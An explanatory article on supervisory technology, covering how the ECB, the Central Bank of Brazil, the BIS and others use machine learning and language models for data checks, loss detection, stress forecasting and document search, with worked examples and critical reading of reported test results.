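# How central banks and financial supervisors use AI in their own oversight work

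## What financial supervisors do and the AI methods they use

Financial supervisors are public authorities that check whether banks, insurers, payment firms and markets follow the rules and stay sound. In many countries the central bank does some or all of this work; elsewhere a separate agency does it. Over the past decade many supervisors have started using machine learning, which learns patterns from data and uses them to make predictions and to classify or flag cases. More recently they have also started using language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can summarise and compare documents, extract information from them and write text. These tools are usually called suptech, short for supervisory technology.

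Regulation sets the rules for financial firms, while supervisors check that firms follow them and intervene when they do not. *Making suptech work* (Gambacorta, Lauridsen and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard economic case for leaving supervision to a public body. A depositor cannot judge a bank's loan book, would find it costly to try, and has good reason to hope another depositor will do it. A public authority does the checking once, on everyone's behalf. Much of its work is therefore getting and interpreting information that firms have and outsiders lack.

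### A year of bank supervision

The supervisory arm of the European Central Bank (ECB) is a convenient example because it publishes detailed counts. It directly supervises the euro area's largest banks together with national authorities. Unless another source is cited, the figures below come from the ECB's annual report on 2025, published in March 2026 (ECB, 2026).

Supervisors begin by setting priorities, choosing which banks to inspect, and sending each bank a simplified calendar of the activities that will need its input. Large or risky banks get more attention than small and simple ones. Banks then use standard templates to report on capital, bad loans, liquidity and other topics, and supervisors ask for extra data when a new risk appears. The reports contain errors, which the ECB traces mainly to misread reporting requirements, faulty software and human mistakes. Since June 2025 it has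 asked banks to explain the cause of any significant revision.

Supervisors do most of their analysis off-site. The ECB and the national authorities together staff a Joint Supervisory Team for each large bank (ECB, 2025). The team's central task is a yearly assessment called the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP), which examines the bank's business model, its governance and risk management, the risks to its capital, and its ability to meet sudden needs for cash (ECB, *What is the SREP?*, 2016). The bank then receives a decision that lists what it must fix and by when, and often how much capital it must hold above the legal minimum. In the 2025 round, the median extra requirement was 2.3% of risk-weighted assets, a measure that counts riskier assets more heavily.

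Supervisors also inspect banks on site. In 2025 the ECB launched 163 such inspections at large banks, including 40 on credit risk and 31 on internal governance. It also launched 77 investigations of the internal models that banks use to calculate their own capital requirements. A stress test covered 96 banks and estimated each bank's losses and remaining capital in a hypothetical severe downturn lasting three years. The results help to set a further capital target for each bank.

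When this work finds a shortcoming, the supervisor issues a measure, either a binding requirement or a recommendation, and then checks whether the bank complies. Inspections and model investigations produced almost 63% of the ECB's new measures in 2025. Fines are much rarer. The ECB imposed six penalties that year, totalling €8.8 million, including one of €187,650 on a bank that had missed a deadline for improving how it identifies climate risks.

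Nearly half of the 2,549 decisions the ECB took on individual banks in 2025 dealt with whether a director or manager was fit for the post. These assessments took 113 days on average. The amount of reading and form-checking in supervisors' work helps explain why tools for handling documents appeal to them at least as much as tools for predicting bank failures.

### Other kinds of oversight

Bank supervisors assess whether individual banks could survive losses, while payment system overseers check whether the systems that move money between banks keep working safely. Overseers work with a stream of transactions, and according to the BIS's *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025), a report to the G20 governments, the volume makes it hard to tell an abnormal payment from a routine one.

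Banks and payment firms monitor their own customers for money laundering and report suspicious transactions to a national financial intelligence unit. Supervisors check whether the firms' controls work. In market surveillance, supervisors search records of orders and trades for signs of insider dealing or price manipulation. The BIS reports that some authorities also use machine learning to sort news and forum posts about an asset by tone and credibility.

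The data available to train AI is very different in each of these fields. There are millions of records of payments and trades, but few are labelled as confirmed cases of crime or abuse. Bank crises are rare and each has its own causes, so a model of them has few examples to learn from, however much data banks submit.

### Where the evidence comes from

A handful of bodies supply most of what is publicly known about supervisors' use of AI:

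- The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), in Basel, belongs to the world's central banks, acts as their bank and publishes research for them. Its Innovation Hub builds prototypes.
- The Financial Stability Institute (FSI), a part of the BIS, helps supervisors to improve their practice. In 2018 it set up the Informal Suptech Network, whose member authorities answer its surveys.
- The Irving Fisher Committee (IFC) is a forum for central bank statisticians, also under the BIS.
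- The Financial Stability Board (FSB) monitors the global financial system and coordinates financial authorities on behalf of the G20.
- The ECB's supervisory arm is the only one of the five that supervises banks itself.

All five are supervisors or work for them. Much of the evidence therefore comes from authorities describing their own tools, which is a reason to give measured tests more weight than reports of satisfaction.

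### The methods

A machine-learning model contains adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes these parameters until the model's outputs fit the recorded outcomes of past cases. The model's usefulness depends on how well it then performs on new cases. Training on cases with labels, such as whether a bank later failed, is called supervised learning, a term unrelated to financial supervision. Early-warning models, which estimate the chance of distress at a bank or in a market some months ahead, are usually trained this way. Anomaly detection doesn't need labels. It flags records that differ from the rest, and a person then investigates why.

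**Decision trees and random forests.** A decision tree sorts cases by one question after another. A tree for spotting weak banks might ask whether more than 5% of a bank's loans are in arrears, then whether its capital fell over the past year, and continue until every bank sits in a small group. If a third of the past banks in a group ran into trouble, the tree gives a new bank in that group a one-in-three chance. A single tree tends to overfit, which means that it learns the accidents of its sample along with the real pattern. A random forest grows many trees on different subsets of the data and combines their answers, so that the accidents largely cancel out. (A relative, the isolation forest, picks out odd records instead of predicting an outcome.)

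A **neural network** passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, applies a fixed non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights. The network can pick up combinations of factors that nobody specified, but it is hard to tell afterwards which input drove a given result. Supervisors can use one to find borrowers whose likely losses a bank has understated. If the bank has set aside too little to cover those losses, the supervisor can demand more. The Central Bank of Brazil has a tool for this task, ADAM, and the BIS mentions both tree-based models and neural networks as suited to it.

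**Graph neural networks** analyse things and the links between them, such as accounts and payments. The model keeps a numerical description of each account and, in each round of calculation, updates it using the descriptions of linked accounts. Suppose money goes from an account at bank A to one at bank B, and then to one at bank C. After one round, the description of the account at B reflects the one at A, and after two rounds the description of the account at C does too. The BIS uses the same chain of payments to show why the method interests anti-money-laundering authorities. Bank A sees the money leave for B, and bank B sees it leave for C, but neither sees the whole route. A model can find that route only if someone has combined the banks' data or arranged for the model to learn across the separate datasets.

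A **text embedding** represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A supervisor could search old inspection reports for "the bank does not check the value of its collateral" and find a passage about outdated property appraisals, even if the passage shares almost no words with the query.

**Language models.** A language model is a very large neural network that generates text by repeatedly estimating which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next and adding it. Most current models use the transformer, a 2017 design that lets the model relate each word in a passage to the others. The model can therefore use the surrounding words to tell whether a bank's "provisions" are money set aside for bad loans or the clauses of a contract. Unlike a decision tree, a language model can take on a new task with few or no examples. *Starting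 with the basics* (Prenio, 2025), an FSI survey of 42 authorities, found that most of the generative AI tools (those that produce new text or images) already in use did basic document work, such as drafting inspection reports or summarising firms' submissions. The main weakness of language models is that they sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations, because they are trained to produce plausible text.

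**Retrieval-augmented generation** makes a language model answer from a chosen store of documents. Typically, the system splits the documents into passages and computes an embedding for each. It then fetches the passages whose embeddings are closest to that of the user's question and gives them to the model along with the question. Unlike fine-tuning, which trains the model further on specialised material, this leaves the model's parameters unchanged. One authority in the FSI survey was building a chatbot of this kind that answers supervisors' questions about regulations and cites the documents it has used. The citations let supervisors check the sources, but they don't show how the model got from the sources to the answer, and they don't help if the search missed an important passage. Prenio's claim that they do away with the "black box" problem therefore seems too generous.

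### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is an alert on a harmless case. A false negative is a real problem that raises no alert. Suppose that a supervisor watches ten banks, three of which are heading for trouble, and that an early-warning model raises an alert on four:

| | Heading for trouble | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 2 | 2 (false positives) |
| No alert | 1 (false negative) | 5 |

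The model caught two of the three troubled banks, but half of its alerts were wrong. It judged seven of the ten banks correctly. A model that never raised an alert would also be right about seven, since seven are healthy, but it would miss all three troubled banks. The overall share of correct answers is therefore a poor measure when the problem is rare, and a test of a supervisory model needs to report both missed troubled banks and false alerts.

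Improving one tends to worsen the other. If the supervisor lowers the score at which the model raises an alert, it may catch the third troubled bank, but it will probably also send staff to review more healthy ones. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A needless review takes some days of work, whereas a missed failure may cost depositors and taxpayers a great deal. Small mistakes still add up. According to the BIS, 95% or more of banks' anti-money-laundering alerts are false positives in many cases, which leaves at most 50 real leads in every 1,000 alerts.

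### The order in which the methods arrived

Some financial supervisors were using AI more than two decades before the word "suptech" existed. In March 1993 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, began using a system that linked reports of large cash transactions and scored them for signs of money laundering, partly with hand-written rules. In 1997 the body that policed the Nasdaq stock market began using a pattern-finding system on about two million transactions a day.

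Machine learning spread through central banks' statistics and research departments before it reached many supervisors. Free software made it cheap to try. An IFC workshop on the subject in October 2021 drew almost 500 people from some 180 institutions. In *Machine learning applications in central banking*, Araujo, Bruno and colleagues describe projects presented there, which ranged from checking data to analysing inflation and supporting supervision. They also recommended downloading a large model that a technology company had already trained and adapting it to the task, a shortcut that has since become normal practice.

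The Monetary Authority of Singapore coined the word "suptech" in 2017. A year later two authors gave it the definition now in wide use, supervisors' use of innovative technology to support their work. "Innovative" is open to interpretation, and about a tenth of the responses to a 2019 survey of 38 institutions described ordinary computer upgrades, according to BFA Global's *The Emergence of 'SupTech'*, by a co-author of the survey. The survey therefore divided supervisory technology into four generations (manual spreadsheets, automated processing, big-data systems and AI) and counted only the last two as suptech. Most of the projects in the survey had begun in 2018 or 2019, and about a third were still experiments. *Suptech applications for anti-money laundering* (2019), an FSI paper, reported that anti-money-laundering work seemed to be ahead of other fields, with authorities pursuing network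 analysis, text mining and machine learning.

Supervisors began using generative AI after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Some authorities added language models to their existing tools for searching and classifying text, as the ECB did in 2025 with Athena, its platform for analysing supervisory documents. By March 2026, when the IFC published the BIS's *Data science in central banking* (2026), central banks were also looking at small language models, which are cheaper and built for narrower tasks, and at AI agents, which carry out a sequence of steps towards a goal instead of answering one question at a time.

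## Finding errors and early signs of distress in bank data

Supervisors need to know that a bank's figures are right before they can use them to judge the bank. Some of the clearest test results for machine learning come from checking these figures, because errors are common and a bank can confirm one by looking up the contract. Forecasting distress is much harder, because there are few past crises to learn from and it can take a year to find out whether a forecast was right.

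### Checking the data

Supervisors have long checked reports with fixed rules, such as that assets must equal liabilities plus capital or that a loan cannot end before it starts. These rules catch only errors that someone foresaw, and many test one field at a time. In Brazil's public credit register, a lender had reported a loan of 957,425 reais to a borrower earning 6,300 reais a month. Either number could be genuine on its own, but the loan equals more than twelve years of the borrower's income.

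The Central Bank of Brazil, which runs the register, found that loan with an isolation forest. Fei Tony Liu and colleagues introduced this method in 2008. It rests on the idea that an odd record is easy to separate from the rest. The algorithm builds each tree in the forest as follows:

1. It draws a random sample of the records.
2. It picks one field at random, such as the interest rate, and then a random value between the lowest and highest rates in the sample. Records below that value go into one group and the rest into another.
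3. It repeats step 2 within each group until every record sits alone or the tree reaches a set depth.

A record's path length in a tree is the number of splits needed to separate it from the other records. The algorithm averages the path lengths over all the trees.

This example uses five invented loans and a forest of three trees. Loan E's rate is 19%, but a clerk left out the decimal point in 19.00 and recorded it as 1900.

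| Loan | Rate (%) | Term (months) | Path length in trees 1, 2 and 3 | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 48 | 3, 4, 4 | 3.67 | 0.37 |
| B | 21 | 60 | 3, 4, 3 | 3.33 | 0.41 |
| C | 24 | 36 | 3, 1, 2 | 2.00 | 0.58 |
| D | 19 | 72 | 3, 3, 4 | 3.33 | 0.41 |
| E | 1,900 | 50 | 1, 2, 1 | 1.33 | 0.70 |

Tree 1 happens to start with the interest rate, so the split can fall anywhere between 18 and 1,900. More than 99% of that range lies above 24, the highest of the correct rates, so a random split will almost certainly leave E on its own. Here it falls at 870. The next split, on the term at 55 months, puts A and C on one side and B and D on the other. One more split separates each pair. Tree 2 starts with the term and splits at 42 months, which isolates C, a harmless loan with a short term, before E.

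The algorithm turns the average path length, h, into an anomaly score:

score = 2^(−h / c(n))

Here n is the number of records in each tree's sample, and c(n) is the average path length to expect in a random tree of that size:

c(n) = 2 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1)) − 2(n−1)/n

For five records, c(n) is 2.57, so loan E scores 2^(−1.33/2.57), or 0.70. A record with an exactly average path length scores 0.5, and the score moves towards 1 for shorter paths and towards 0 for longer ones. With a threshold of 0.65, the forest flags only E. Loan C scores closer to the threshold than it should, partly because tree 2 happened to isolate it on the first split. A larger forest reduces the effect of such chance splits.

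*Leveraging Machine Learning to Enhance Credit Data Quality* (Masunda, Peixoto and Pereira, 2025) describes how the central bank applied the method to payroll loans, which are repaid directly from the borrower's salary. The register receives 1.1 billion loan records of all kinds each month, far too many for staff to read. The central bank built 100 trees, each from a 10% sample of more than 55 million loans, using four fields (interest rate, term, amount lent and the borrower's income). It then sent the flagged loans back to the lenders, which had to investigate each one and report whether the data were wrong.

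The first version flagged 278 loans at nine lenders. Eight of the lenders replied about 206 of the loans and confirmed errors in 179, so precision, the share of alerts that turn out to be right, was 87%. The flagged values included an interest rate of 9,999%, a term of 68 years and a monthly income of about two trillion reais. Most of the 27 false positives were unusual but correct loans to people who earned more than 30,000 reais a month or borrowed more than 500,000. The central bank then built a separate model for high earners, and precision rose to 97%.

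The central bank received no verdict on 72 of the flagged loans, so the first version's true precision could be between 64% and 90%. It measured the redesigned models' 97% precision on the same reviewed loans that had exposed the problem, and the models may do worse on new ones. Precision also leaves out false negatives. Estimating those would require checking a random sample of the loans that raised no alert.

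In Brazil, the lenders decide whether flagged figures are wrong. That saves the central bank work, but a lender that has misreported a figure on purpose can confirm it. Germany's Bundesbank has tested a two-step routine that relies on experts instead, according to the online annex to *Artificial intelligence in central banking* by Araujo, Doerr and colleagues. An algorithm first marks possible outliers in data used for official euro area statistics. Experts then review them, and their feedback is used to refine the algorithm. The Bundesbank tested several algorithms against outliers that people had found by hand. Several did well, especially with feedback, and isolation forests performed strongly across different datasets.

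An isolation forest doesn't need labelled errors to run, but feedback from reviewers can still improve it. Their answers can show that the threshold is too low, that a field adds nothing, or, as in Brazil, that the model is comparing records that don't belong together.

An authority can use only as many flags as its experts have time to check. *Variational autoencoders for multivariate time-series outlier detection* describes an alternative to the isolation forest that addresses this limit. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses data into a few numbers and then rebuilds an approximation of the original from them. If it rebuilds an observation badly, the observation is probably unusual. Staff can raise the reconstruction error needed to trigger a flag until they have time to check every flag, but this may let real errors in the data through.

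Isolation forests also need numerical data, because the algorithm splits the data at a value between a field's lowest and highest. Many fields in financial data are categories, such as a currency or the country of the other party to a trade. The ECB ran into this problem with the data behind the euro short-term rate, a benchmark based on what euro area banks pay to borrow overnight without collateral, because most of the fields are categories. The Bank of Israel uses isolation forests, among other methods, on a large dataset of derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else.

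*Machine learning for anomaly detection in datasets with categorical variables* (Accornero and Boscariol, 2022) first uses an algorithm to convert categories, such as countries, into numbers, and then looks for outliers. Numbering the countries alphabetically would not work, because a random cut would then treat Austria and Belgium as similar, and Austria and Spain as far apart. A simple alternative, for example, is to replace each country with its share of all trades. Trades with rare countries then get low values, and random cuts tend to separate them early. The choice of conversion partly determines which records look unusual, so it needs testing along with the forest.

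### Finding loans whose losses a bank understates

A bank can report its figures without typing errors and still give a false picture of its health. Suppose it has lent 10 million reais to a company in trouble and should expect to lose 70% of the money. If it has set aside only 1 million reais instead of 7 million, its capital looks 6 million higher than it should. Banks have an incentive to underestimate these losses, and supervisors have traditionally caught such shortfalls by reading loan files during inspections.

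The Central Bank of Brazil built ADAM to do this search across all of a lender's borrowers. According to Araujo and colleagues, ADAM takes in about 300 data points on each borrower, and the central bank trained it on almost 11,000 past analyses by supervisors. It contains three models. One identifies borrowers on whom the lender is likely to lose everything. It uses gradient boosting, which builds decision trees in sequence so that each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. (The trees in a random forest grow independently.)

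The central bank uses neural networks to identify borrowers with expected losses of 70% or 50%. It had fewer examples of these, so it reused the first layers of a network it had trained on cases of total loss. This way, the new networks did not have to learn everything from a small sample.

ADAM returns a list of borrowers for whom the lender has set aside too little, an explanation of each prediction, and an estimate of how correct provisions would change the lender's capital ratio. For example, if a bank has capital of 100 million reais and risk-weighted assets of 1 billion, a total shortfall of 6 million would lower its capital ratio from 10% to 9.4%, ignoring tax and other adjustments. The supervisor can then see whether the shortfall is minor or brings the bank close to its minimum capital ratio.

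The tool can process more than three million borrowers a day, according to the central bank's 2021 annual report, which De Jonghe (2024) quotes in *Discussion of The disciplining effect of bank supervision*. The report estimated that ten inspectors would need over 70 years to do the same job, while Fintech News Switzerland gives about 30 years. These estimates imply that each inspector would review roughly 17 or 40 borrowers per working day, respectively, so the comparison depends heavily on how closely inspectors are assumed to read each file.

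Accuracy is harder to judge. The annual report mentioned "a very low number of false positives" but gave no rate. ADAM also learned from inspectors' conclusions, so if they tended to overlook a certain kind of bad loan, ADAM probably does too, and a test against past inspections might not reveal it.

There is little public information about ADAM's current state. In October 2025 the BIS described it as a working tool, but referred readers to a 2021 survey for details. According to Costa (2022), Brazil was to adopt IFRS 9, an international accounting standard with its own rules for measuring expected losses, in 2025. Inspectors' older conclusions may not always match what the new rules require, which is a good reason to retest the models on recent cases.

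Degryse, Huylebroek and van Doornik (2025), in *Technological Innovation in Bank Supervision*, studied whether banks in Brazil changed their behaviour after suptech tools raised a concern and supervisors followed it up. They compared how these banks and other banks changed from before the intervention to after it, and attributed the difference to the intervention. Bad loans and provisions both rose by around 20% as shares of total assets, so a bank with bad loans of 5% of assets would go to about 6%.

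The banks were probably admitting to losses they already had. *The disciplining effect of bank supervision*, the working paper behind the study, reports that banks reclassified more loans as non-performing. The effect was stronger when the alert concerned a breach of the rules and when more experienced supervisors handled it.

These results do not test ADAM. De Jonghe points out that the sample runs from 2008 to 2021 and asks which tools the central bank had before 2019. He also suggests further comparisons with alerts that supervisors did not act on and with interventions that no alert had prompted. Without these comparisons, it is hard to know how much of the effect came from the software and how much from a supervisor contacting the bank.

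### Early-warning models

ADAM looks for losses that a bank should already have recognised, while early-warning models predict future distress. Such a model might use a bank's capital, bad loans, profits and reliance on short-term funding at the end of each quarter to predict whether the bank will fail, need a rescue or get a sharply worse rating from its supervisor within a year.

A model's measured accuracy depends heavily on how researchers split the data. If they divide bank records at random between training and testing, some banks from the 2008 crisis end up in each set, so the model trains on data from the crisis it is supposed to predict. A fairer test is to train the model on data up to a certain date and measure its accuracy only on later data, which is closer to what a supervisor would face.

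In 2019, Süss and Treitel published an early Bank of England study on predicting bank distress. They used supervisors' confidential assessments of UK banks to define distress, and a random forest outperformed the other models they tried. It still performed best when they changed the weight given to missing a troubled bank relative to raising a false alarm.

The share of alerts that are false depends on how rare trouble is. If two out of every 100 banks get into trouble in a normal year, a model that catches 80% of troubled banks and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones will produce, on average, 1.6 correct alerts and 9.8 false ones per 100 banks, so only about one alert in seven is correct.

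Such a model may still be worth having. If a review costs R and would prevent a failure that costs F, the expected saving is F times the chance of failure, so the review is worth its cost when the estimated chance of failure is above R / F. If a failure costs 50 times as much as a review, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%. In practice nobody knows F precisely, and a review doesn't always prevent the failure. *Suptech tools for prudential supervision and their use during the pandemic* (2021), an FSI survey of 71 tools, lists the difficulty of choosing suitable parameters as an obstacle to wider use.

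Recent BIS research forecasts stress in markets, where prices provide new data every day. In *Predicting financial market stress with machine learning*, Aldasoro, Hördahl and colleagues (2025) built daily indices, starting in 2003, of conditions in three US markets: government bonds, foreign exchange, and the money markets where banks and firms borrow for short periods. Each index combines measures of volatility, difficulty of trading, and price gaps that traders would normally close. A random forest then forecasts the indices three to twelve months ahead using 44 predictors, including flows into investment funds and bond dealers' holdings of securities.

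The forest estimates a range of possible outcomes because supervisors care most about the worst ones. One of its forecasts is the 90th percentile, a level that the index should exceed only one time in ten. Aldasoro and colleagues measure the errors with quantile loss, which at the 90th percentile penalizes underestimating stress nine times as much as overestimating it by the same amount. The loss is 0.9 times the gap when the outcome is above the forecast and 0.1 times the gap when it is below. If the forecast is 1, the loss is 0.9 when the index reaches 2 and 0.1 when it falls to 0.

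In three-month-ahead forecasts for the foreign exchange market, the random forest's loss at this percentile was 27% lower than that of a simple model that uses only the index's own past, the largest gain in the study. A linear model with all 44 predictors did worse because it overfitted. It beat the simple model on the data used to fit it, but on later data its loss in twelve-month-ahead forecasts of the government bond index was 18% higher.

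A lower quantile loss means that the forecasts were more accurate on average, but it does not measure how many stress episodes the model would have caught or how many false alarms it would have raised. Counting those requires setting a threshold for an alarm.

In *Harnessing artificial intelligence for monitoring financial markets*, Aquilina, Araujo and colleagues (2025) try to predict one narrow symptom of stress, a gap between the direct exchange rate for two currencies and the rate implied by trading through a third. If a euro buys 1.10 dollars and a dollar buys 150 yen, a euro should buy 165 yen. When the direct price differs noticeably from that, traders can profit by trading all three currencies, and they usually close the gap quickly. A gap that persists suggests that something is stopping them. The model forecasts the average gap over a 20-day window that begins 60 business days ahead.

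The model is a recurrent neural network, which processes data in order and carries forward a summary of what came before. Its inputs are more than 100 daily series, including share-price volatility, government bond yields and exchange rates. At each point in time, it gives every input a weight that supervisors can inspect. If the weight on one series suddenly rises, they know to examine that series.

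Aquilina and colleagues trained the model on data up to the end of 2020 and tested it on three and a half years from 2021 to 2024. It signalled elevated risk about three months before March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed and UBS agreed to take over Credit Suisse. It did so again before stress in the US government bond market in October 2023. But it essentially failed to forecast the disruption at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, even though its training data covered that period. Aquilina and colleagues attribute this failure to the shock coming from outside the financial system.

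They also report that the model's forecasts fluctuate less than the market data and simpler models' forecasts, and conclude that supervisors can trust its warnings more. Smoothness alone is weak evidence for this, because a forecast that never moved would raise no false alarms but would miss every crisis. Their policy brief contains no count of hits, misses and false alarms at a stated threshold, which would be the natural test.

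### Why crises are hard to learn from

An article from the Systemic Risk Centre (January 2026) reviewed both BIS models and called them promising, but still described predicting market stress as elusive. The main obstacle is the small number of crises, which faster computers and larger models will not change.

A large dataset can hide this shortage. The euro-yen study has almost 900 daily forecasts over three and a half years, but each one covers a 20-day average, so forecasts made on successive days overlap almost completely. The test period contains only about 44 separate 20-day windows, and the policy brief names two episodes of stress that the model anticipated. A model that catches only half of all episodes would still have a one-in-four chance of catching both. Aldasoro and colleagues have two decades of data, yet their money market index stayed largely subdued outside the 2008 financial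 crisis and the pandemic.

Crises also differ in their causes. Losses on US mortgages were central to the 2008 crisis, and a virus set off the one in 2020. In 2023 Silicon Valley Bank failed after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors withdrew their money within days. A model trained to detect signs of bad mortgage lending may not flag a bank that holds mostly safe government bonds.

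The financial system changes between crises as well, sometimes so much that an indicator disappears. Two inputs to Aldasoro and colleagues' money market index depend on LIBOR, a benchmark for what banks charge each other for loans. Banks stopped submitting rates for the US dollar version in mid-2023. Supervisors also cause some of the changes. They raise capital requirements after a crisis, so a capital ratio that once indicated safety may no longer do so. If they act on an alert and save a bank, the records will show a healthy bank and a false positive. A model retrained on those records would learn to ignore the signs that made the intervention possible.

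One common response is to predict something milder that happens more often, which gives the model more examples. Market researchers forecast price gaps, and bank supervisors can use poor ratings instead of failures, as Süss and Treitel did. But the model then no longer predicts crises or failures directly. A persistent gap in the price of the yen, for example, is a sign of friction, and most friction doesn't end in a crisis. Researchers can also pool crises from many countries, but this mixes banking systems that work under different rules.

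Comparing a model with a simple one is another safeguard, and it takes little effort. The linear model with 44 predictors would have looked like an improvement if Aldasoro and colleagues had tested it only on the data used to fit it.

The BIS concludes that data-hungry models are limited on their own because crises are rare and differ from one another, and that human judgement has to remain part of the process. In practice, this means treating an alert as a reason to investigate. Aquilina and colleagues automate the first part of the investigation. When their model forecasts stress, a language model searches the financial news for the indicators with the highest weights. Given only news from July 2023, it produced a shortlist of risks that included disagreement over the Federal Reserve's policy, which turned out to matter in October.

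This example is encouraging but easy to overrate. A shortlist has several chances to be right. If the language model was trained after October 2023, its training data may also have included accounts of what happened, even if the researchers gave it only older articles. And the time gained may be shorter than three months. According to the BIS's summary of the working paper *Harnessing artificial intelligence for monitoring financial markets*, the searches in case studies pointed to the relevant drivers "days before turbulence". A live trial that recorded the alerts and shortlists before anyone knew the outcome would be a much stronger test.

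None of these methods helps much with a shock that has no precedent in the data. For such a shock, supervisors can write the scenario themselves and estimate each bank's losses in a stress test.

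## Reading and checking documents with language models

Banks send supervisors figures and many text documents, including board minutes, recovery plans, audit reports and the legal terms of their bonds. Supervisors also write their own inspection reports and decisions. A language model can help them find a passage in these documents, extract a fact, or check a whole document against the rules. Search is the easiest of these tasks and checking is the hardest, partly because mistakes in checking are harder to notice. A supervisor can see at once that a search result is irrelevant, but someone has to read a bond contract to discover that the model overlooked a clause in it.

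### Finding the right passage

During an on-site inspection, a bank hands over many documents, often in its national language. Hoppe (2025), in *Benefits from advanced technology infrastructure in supervision*, describes how ECB inspectors use Athena to work through them. Athena translates the documents into English. The inspectors then choose which ones to focus on and enter a list of questions, and Athena answers from those documents, citing the exact source of each answer. For data, the ECB has Agora, which brings its supervisory datasets together on one platform where supervisors can ask for figures in ordinary language instead of writing database queries.

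Hoppe's article appeared in the ECB's own newsletter and gives no error rates for either tool. Heimdall translates and screens the questionnaires that banks submit about new directors. The average assessment time fell from 109 days in 2023 to 97 days in 2024, which Hoppe attributes partly to Heimdall. But the average was 113 days in 2025, according to the ECB's annual report. Unless the two sources count differently, either the gain did not last or something else outweighed it.

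The Federal Reserve's Language Extraction Engine, LEX, combines large collections of text with experts' lists of key terms. According to the BIS, it helps supervisors find relevant material across millions of files. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory 2025*, which covers its Board in Washington, does not list LEX by name, but it does list a search engine for bank examiners, in use since June 2025, that returns documents "in original unaltered form". Because it returns the originals, it cannot misquote a document, though it can miss one or return the wrong one. The Board was still developing a second tool that searches by meaning.

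Some chatbots write their own answers to questions about regulations. Their developers put much of their effort into the search that finds the relevant passages first. Prenio describes one authority that has added a dictionary of acronyms, so that a question about the "LCR" can also find passages on the "liquidity coverage ratio". Another is testing whether to store the links between rules as well as their text, which could help when one regulation defines a term that another uses but may cost more to run. A third is building a chatbot on past rulings in disputes between financial firms and their customers, so that similar cases get similar treatment. The Bundesbank has a tool called RegBot or SupBot that answers supervisors' questions and shows the sources, according to GFTN's *GenAI in Action*, a summary of a panel discussion.

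### A search system for past inspection findings

An ECB staff member has published a much more detailed test of a search tool. When ECB inspectors investigate a bank's internal model, they write up each shortcoming as a finding, and the team that supervises the bank decides what to require in response. Banks with the same shortcoming should get the same treatment, so the team looks for similar past findings. *LLM-based IR-system for Bank Supervisors* (Aarab, 2025) describes an information retrieval (IR) system that searches for them and reports a test on about 7,000 findings from investigations since 2017.

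The system combines three ways of measuring similarity.

BM25, a word-matching formula, gives a past finding points for each word it shares with the new one. Rare words count for more than common ones, and the formula corrects for length. Aarab also made the software treat each reference to a legal article as a single word, so that "182(1)(f)" doesn't break up into meaningless pieces.

**Embeddings.** A small neural network turns each finding into a list of 384 numbers. The system compares two lists, u and v, by their cosine similarity:

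similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of each number in u times the matching number in v. The bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The similarity can range from −1 to 1. For example, if each list had only two numbers, the similarity of (3, 4) and (4, 3) would be 24 / (5 × 5), or 0.96, and that of (3, 4) and (4, −3) would be 0.

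Aarab had no labelled pairs of similar findings to train the network on, so the training procedure deleted half of each text at random and taught the network to reconstruct the original. The network trained first on articles of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation and then on the findings themselves, which gave it practice with the vocabulary of bank supervision.

Each finding comes with a list of the legal articles it concerns. To compare a past finding with another, the system divides the number of articles they share by the number that appear in either list, and drops the past finding if the result is below one third. For example, if one finding lists Articles 179, 180 and 181 and the other lists 180, 181 and 182, they share two of four articles, so the system keeps the past finding. A similar filter uses the structure of the regulation, in which 181(a) and 181(b) both belong to Article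 181.

The full system ranks the remaining findings by the average of their word-matching and embedding scores.

Aarab measured the rankings in two ways. The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result, so it is 0.5 if the first relevant result is second. Average precision takes all the relevant results into account. For example, if three past findings are relevant and the system ranks them first, third and sixth, the share of results so far that are relevant is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6 at those positions, and the average precision is the mean of these, 0.72. Averaging each measure over all the test searches gives the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) and the mean average precision (MAP).

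| Ranking method | MAP, no article filter | MRR, no article filter | MAP, with filter | MRR, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Word matching (best version) | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Embeddings before extra training | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Embeddings after extra training | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Word matching and trained embeddings | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.93 |

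The full system, in the bottom row, reached a MAP of 0.83 and an MRR of 0.93 (the paper's abstract gives 0.92). An MRR of 0.93 would result if, for example, the top result was relevant in 86 of 100 searches and the second result was the first relevant one in the other 14.

Much of this success comes from the article filter. With the filter on, even a random order scores 0.57, and word matching alone comes within 0.01 of the full system on both measures. An authority that has carefully tagged its findings with legal articles may therefore get most of the benefit from word matching, a much older technique. The extra training also mattered more than choosing a specialised model. FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text, scored only 0.33 on MAP without the filter.

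The scores probably overstate how well the system would search the full archive. Nobody had identified which of the 7,000 findings were relevant to each test case, so Aarab mixed the few known matches into small random samples of the archive and had the system search those. In the simulation Aarab used to check this approach, each sample held 100 random findings and three known matches, which are easier to find there than among thousands of documents. Some samples also contain relevant findings that nobody had labelled, which lowers the scores slightly, so even a perfect system would score only about 0.94 on MAP.

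Aarab also asked experts to judge the top ten results for seven findings. The full system had a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 0.82, against 0.75 for word matching. With only seven searches, moving the first relevant result from second place to first in a single search would produce a gap of about 0.07.

A similar past finding can be a poor precedent if the rules have changed since the ECB dealt with it, a limitation Aarab acknowledges. Aarab suggests a generative model could eventually draft the new measure from past ones. For now, the system only retrieves text that ECB staff have already written, so it cannot invent a precedent.

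### Extracting facts from a prospectus

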